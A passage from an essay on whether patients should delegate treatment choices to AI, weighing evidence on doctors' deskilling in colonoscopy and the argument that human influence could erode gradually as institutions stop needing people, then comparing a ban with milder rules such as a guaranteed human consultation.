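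A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the first and last hardly differed after adjustment. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

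Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This offers little reassurance to a patient who wants a human to examine him while everyone else gets the AI, because his doctor, like the Polish ones, would still be using AI with other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and calls that evidence an early signal.

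A slower loss could come from reduced training. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon take over. If hospitals trained fewer urologists for this reason, they couldn't quickly make up the shortage when patients asked to see one.

### Whether institutions still have to answer to people

Rothman worried about institutions that already had power over patients, while Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when institutions stop needing people. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. *Rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily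 ignore them.

If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. Firms and countries that kept humans in charge might lose out to those that didn't. People could therefore lose their influence without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become permanent.

A woman who never used AI would lose influence along with everyone else. Her neighbour couldn't consent to that for her by letting an AI manage his savings. He hadn't agreed to lose influence himself either, only to have help with his money.

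But decisions like his are a small part of the argument, which is mainly about employers and governments replacing workers. A patient who lets an AI choose surgery for him still votes and pays taxes. His delegation has more effect on his relationship with the hospital, which has to satisfy patients partly because they can refuse treatment or go elsewhere. If nine in ten patients accepted whatever one AI picked, the hospital and the drug companies would have more reason to please the AI's developer than to please the patients.

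*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume both uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. Both assumptions are open to doubt. If progress stalls while governments still need workers, the workers keep their leverage. A government with another source of income may still answer to its citizens, as Norway's does despite its oil revenue.

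Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to work. They also doubt that voters could solve the problem by having the state share out AI profits, because depending on the state for income would give it leverage over them. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't show that voters would fail to protect themselves while they still had power. The argument is a reason to watch for a loss of influence, but a much weaker reason to stop a patient from delegating.

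### Whether this would condemn any popular service

Almost any popular service takes something from people who don't use it. Once most people had mobile phones, companies removed many phone boxes. Someone who liked phone boxes lost out, but the people who bought mobiles didn't wrong her. An argument against mass delegation fails if it also implies that buying a mobile phone is wrong.

The man who wants to choose his treatment has a right to an explanation, whereas nobody had a right to a phone box on the corner. Ninety other men can waive their own right to an explanation, but not his. If he needs 45 minutes to understand his options and the clinic gives him 18, the clinic has failed him. The men who delegated have done nothing wrong, so this answer accepts much of the objection.

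It is less clear that a patient has a right to a doctor who works well without AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gap exists because using AI makes doctors worse at examinations without it. But if AI does improve examinations, a patient who insists on doing without it may be more like the woman who misses phone boxes.

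The comparison with phone boxes is weakest for political influence. Everyone has a claim to some say in how their country is run, and people who lost that say might be unable to get it back.

### A ban and some milder rules

In the clinic, a ban on delegation would require 45 minutes for each of the 100 men, or 75 hours of doctors' time a week in total. If the clinic still had only 30 hours, each man would get 18 minutes, including the ten whom the ban was supposed to protect. The ban would also force the other 90 to make a decision they didn't want to make.

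Another reason to be wary of bans, according to Calabresi and Melamed, is that a ban usually benefits some group and may have been passed for that reason. For example, a law that stops sellers from disclaiming liability helps buyers who are injured by a product, at the expense of buyers who pay more and are never hurt. A ban on letting AI choose treatments would protect doctors' jobs, even if its supporters said it was meant to protect patients.

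A guaranteed human option would cost much less. The clinic could book 45 minutes for anyone who asked without needing extra doctors, because the 30 hours already include that time. Keeping the nurse would cost £16 a week for each of the 100 men. The clinic also could not charge more or make patients wait longer for this appointment, or they would soon learn not to ask for it.

Patients should also be able to take a decision back easily, but this helps only if a competent doctor is still there to discuss it with them. Hospitals could make doctors work without AI on some days to keep up their skills. But the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their detection rate without it still fell. If the AI caused the fall, regular practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Hospitals would need to measure how well doctors work without AI and retrain those who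 get worse.

These rules wouldn't stop employers and governments from replacing people, but neither would a ban on patients' waivers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. A health service could record how many patients delegate, to whom, and how long the others wait for a full consultation. If that wait grew as more patients delegated, managers could add appointments before these consultations stopped being available.
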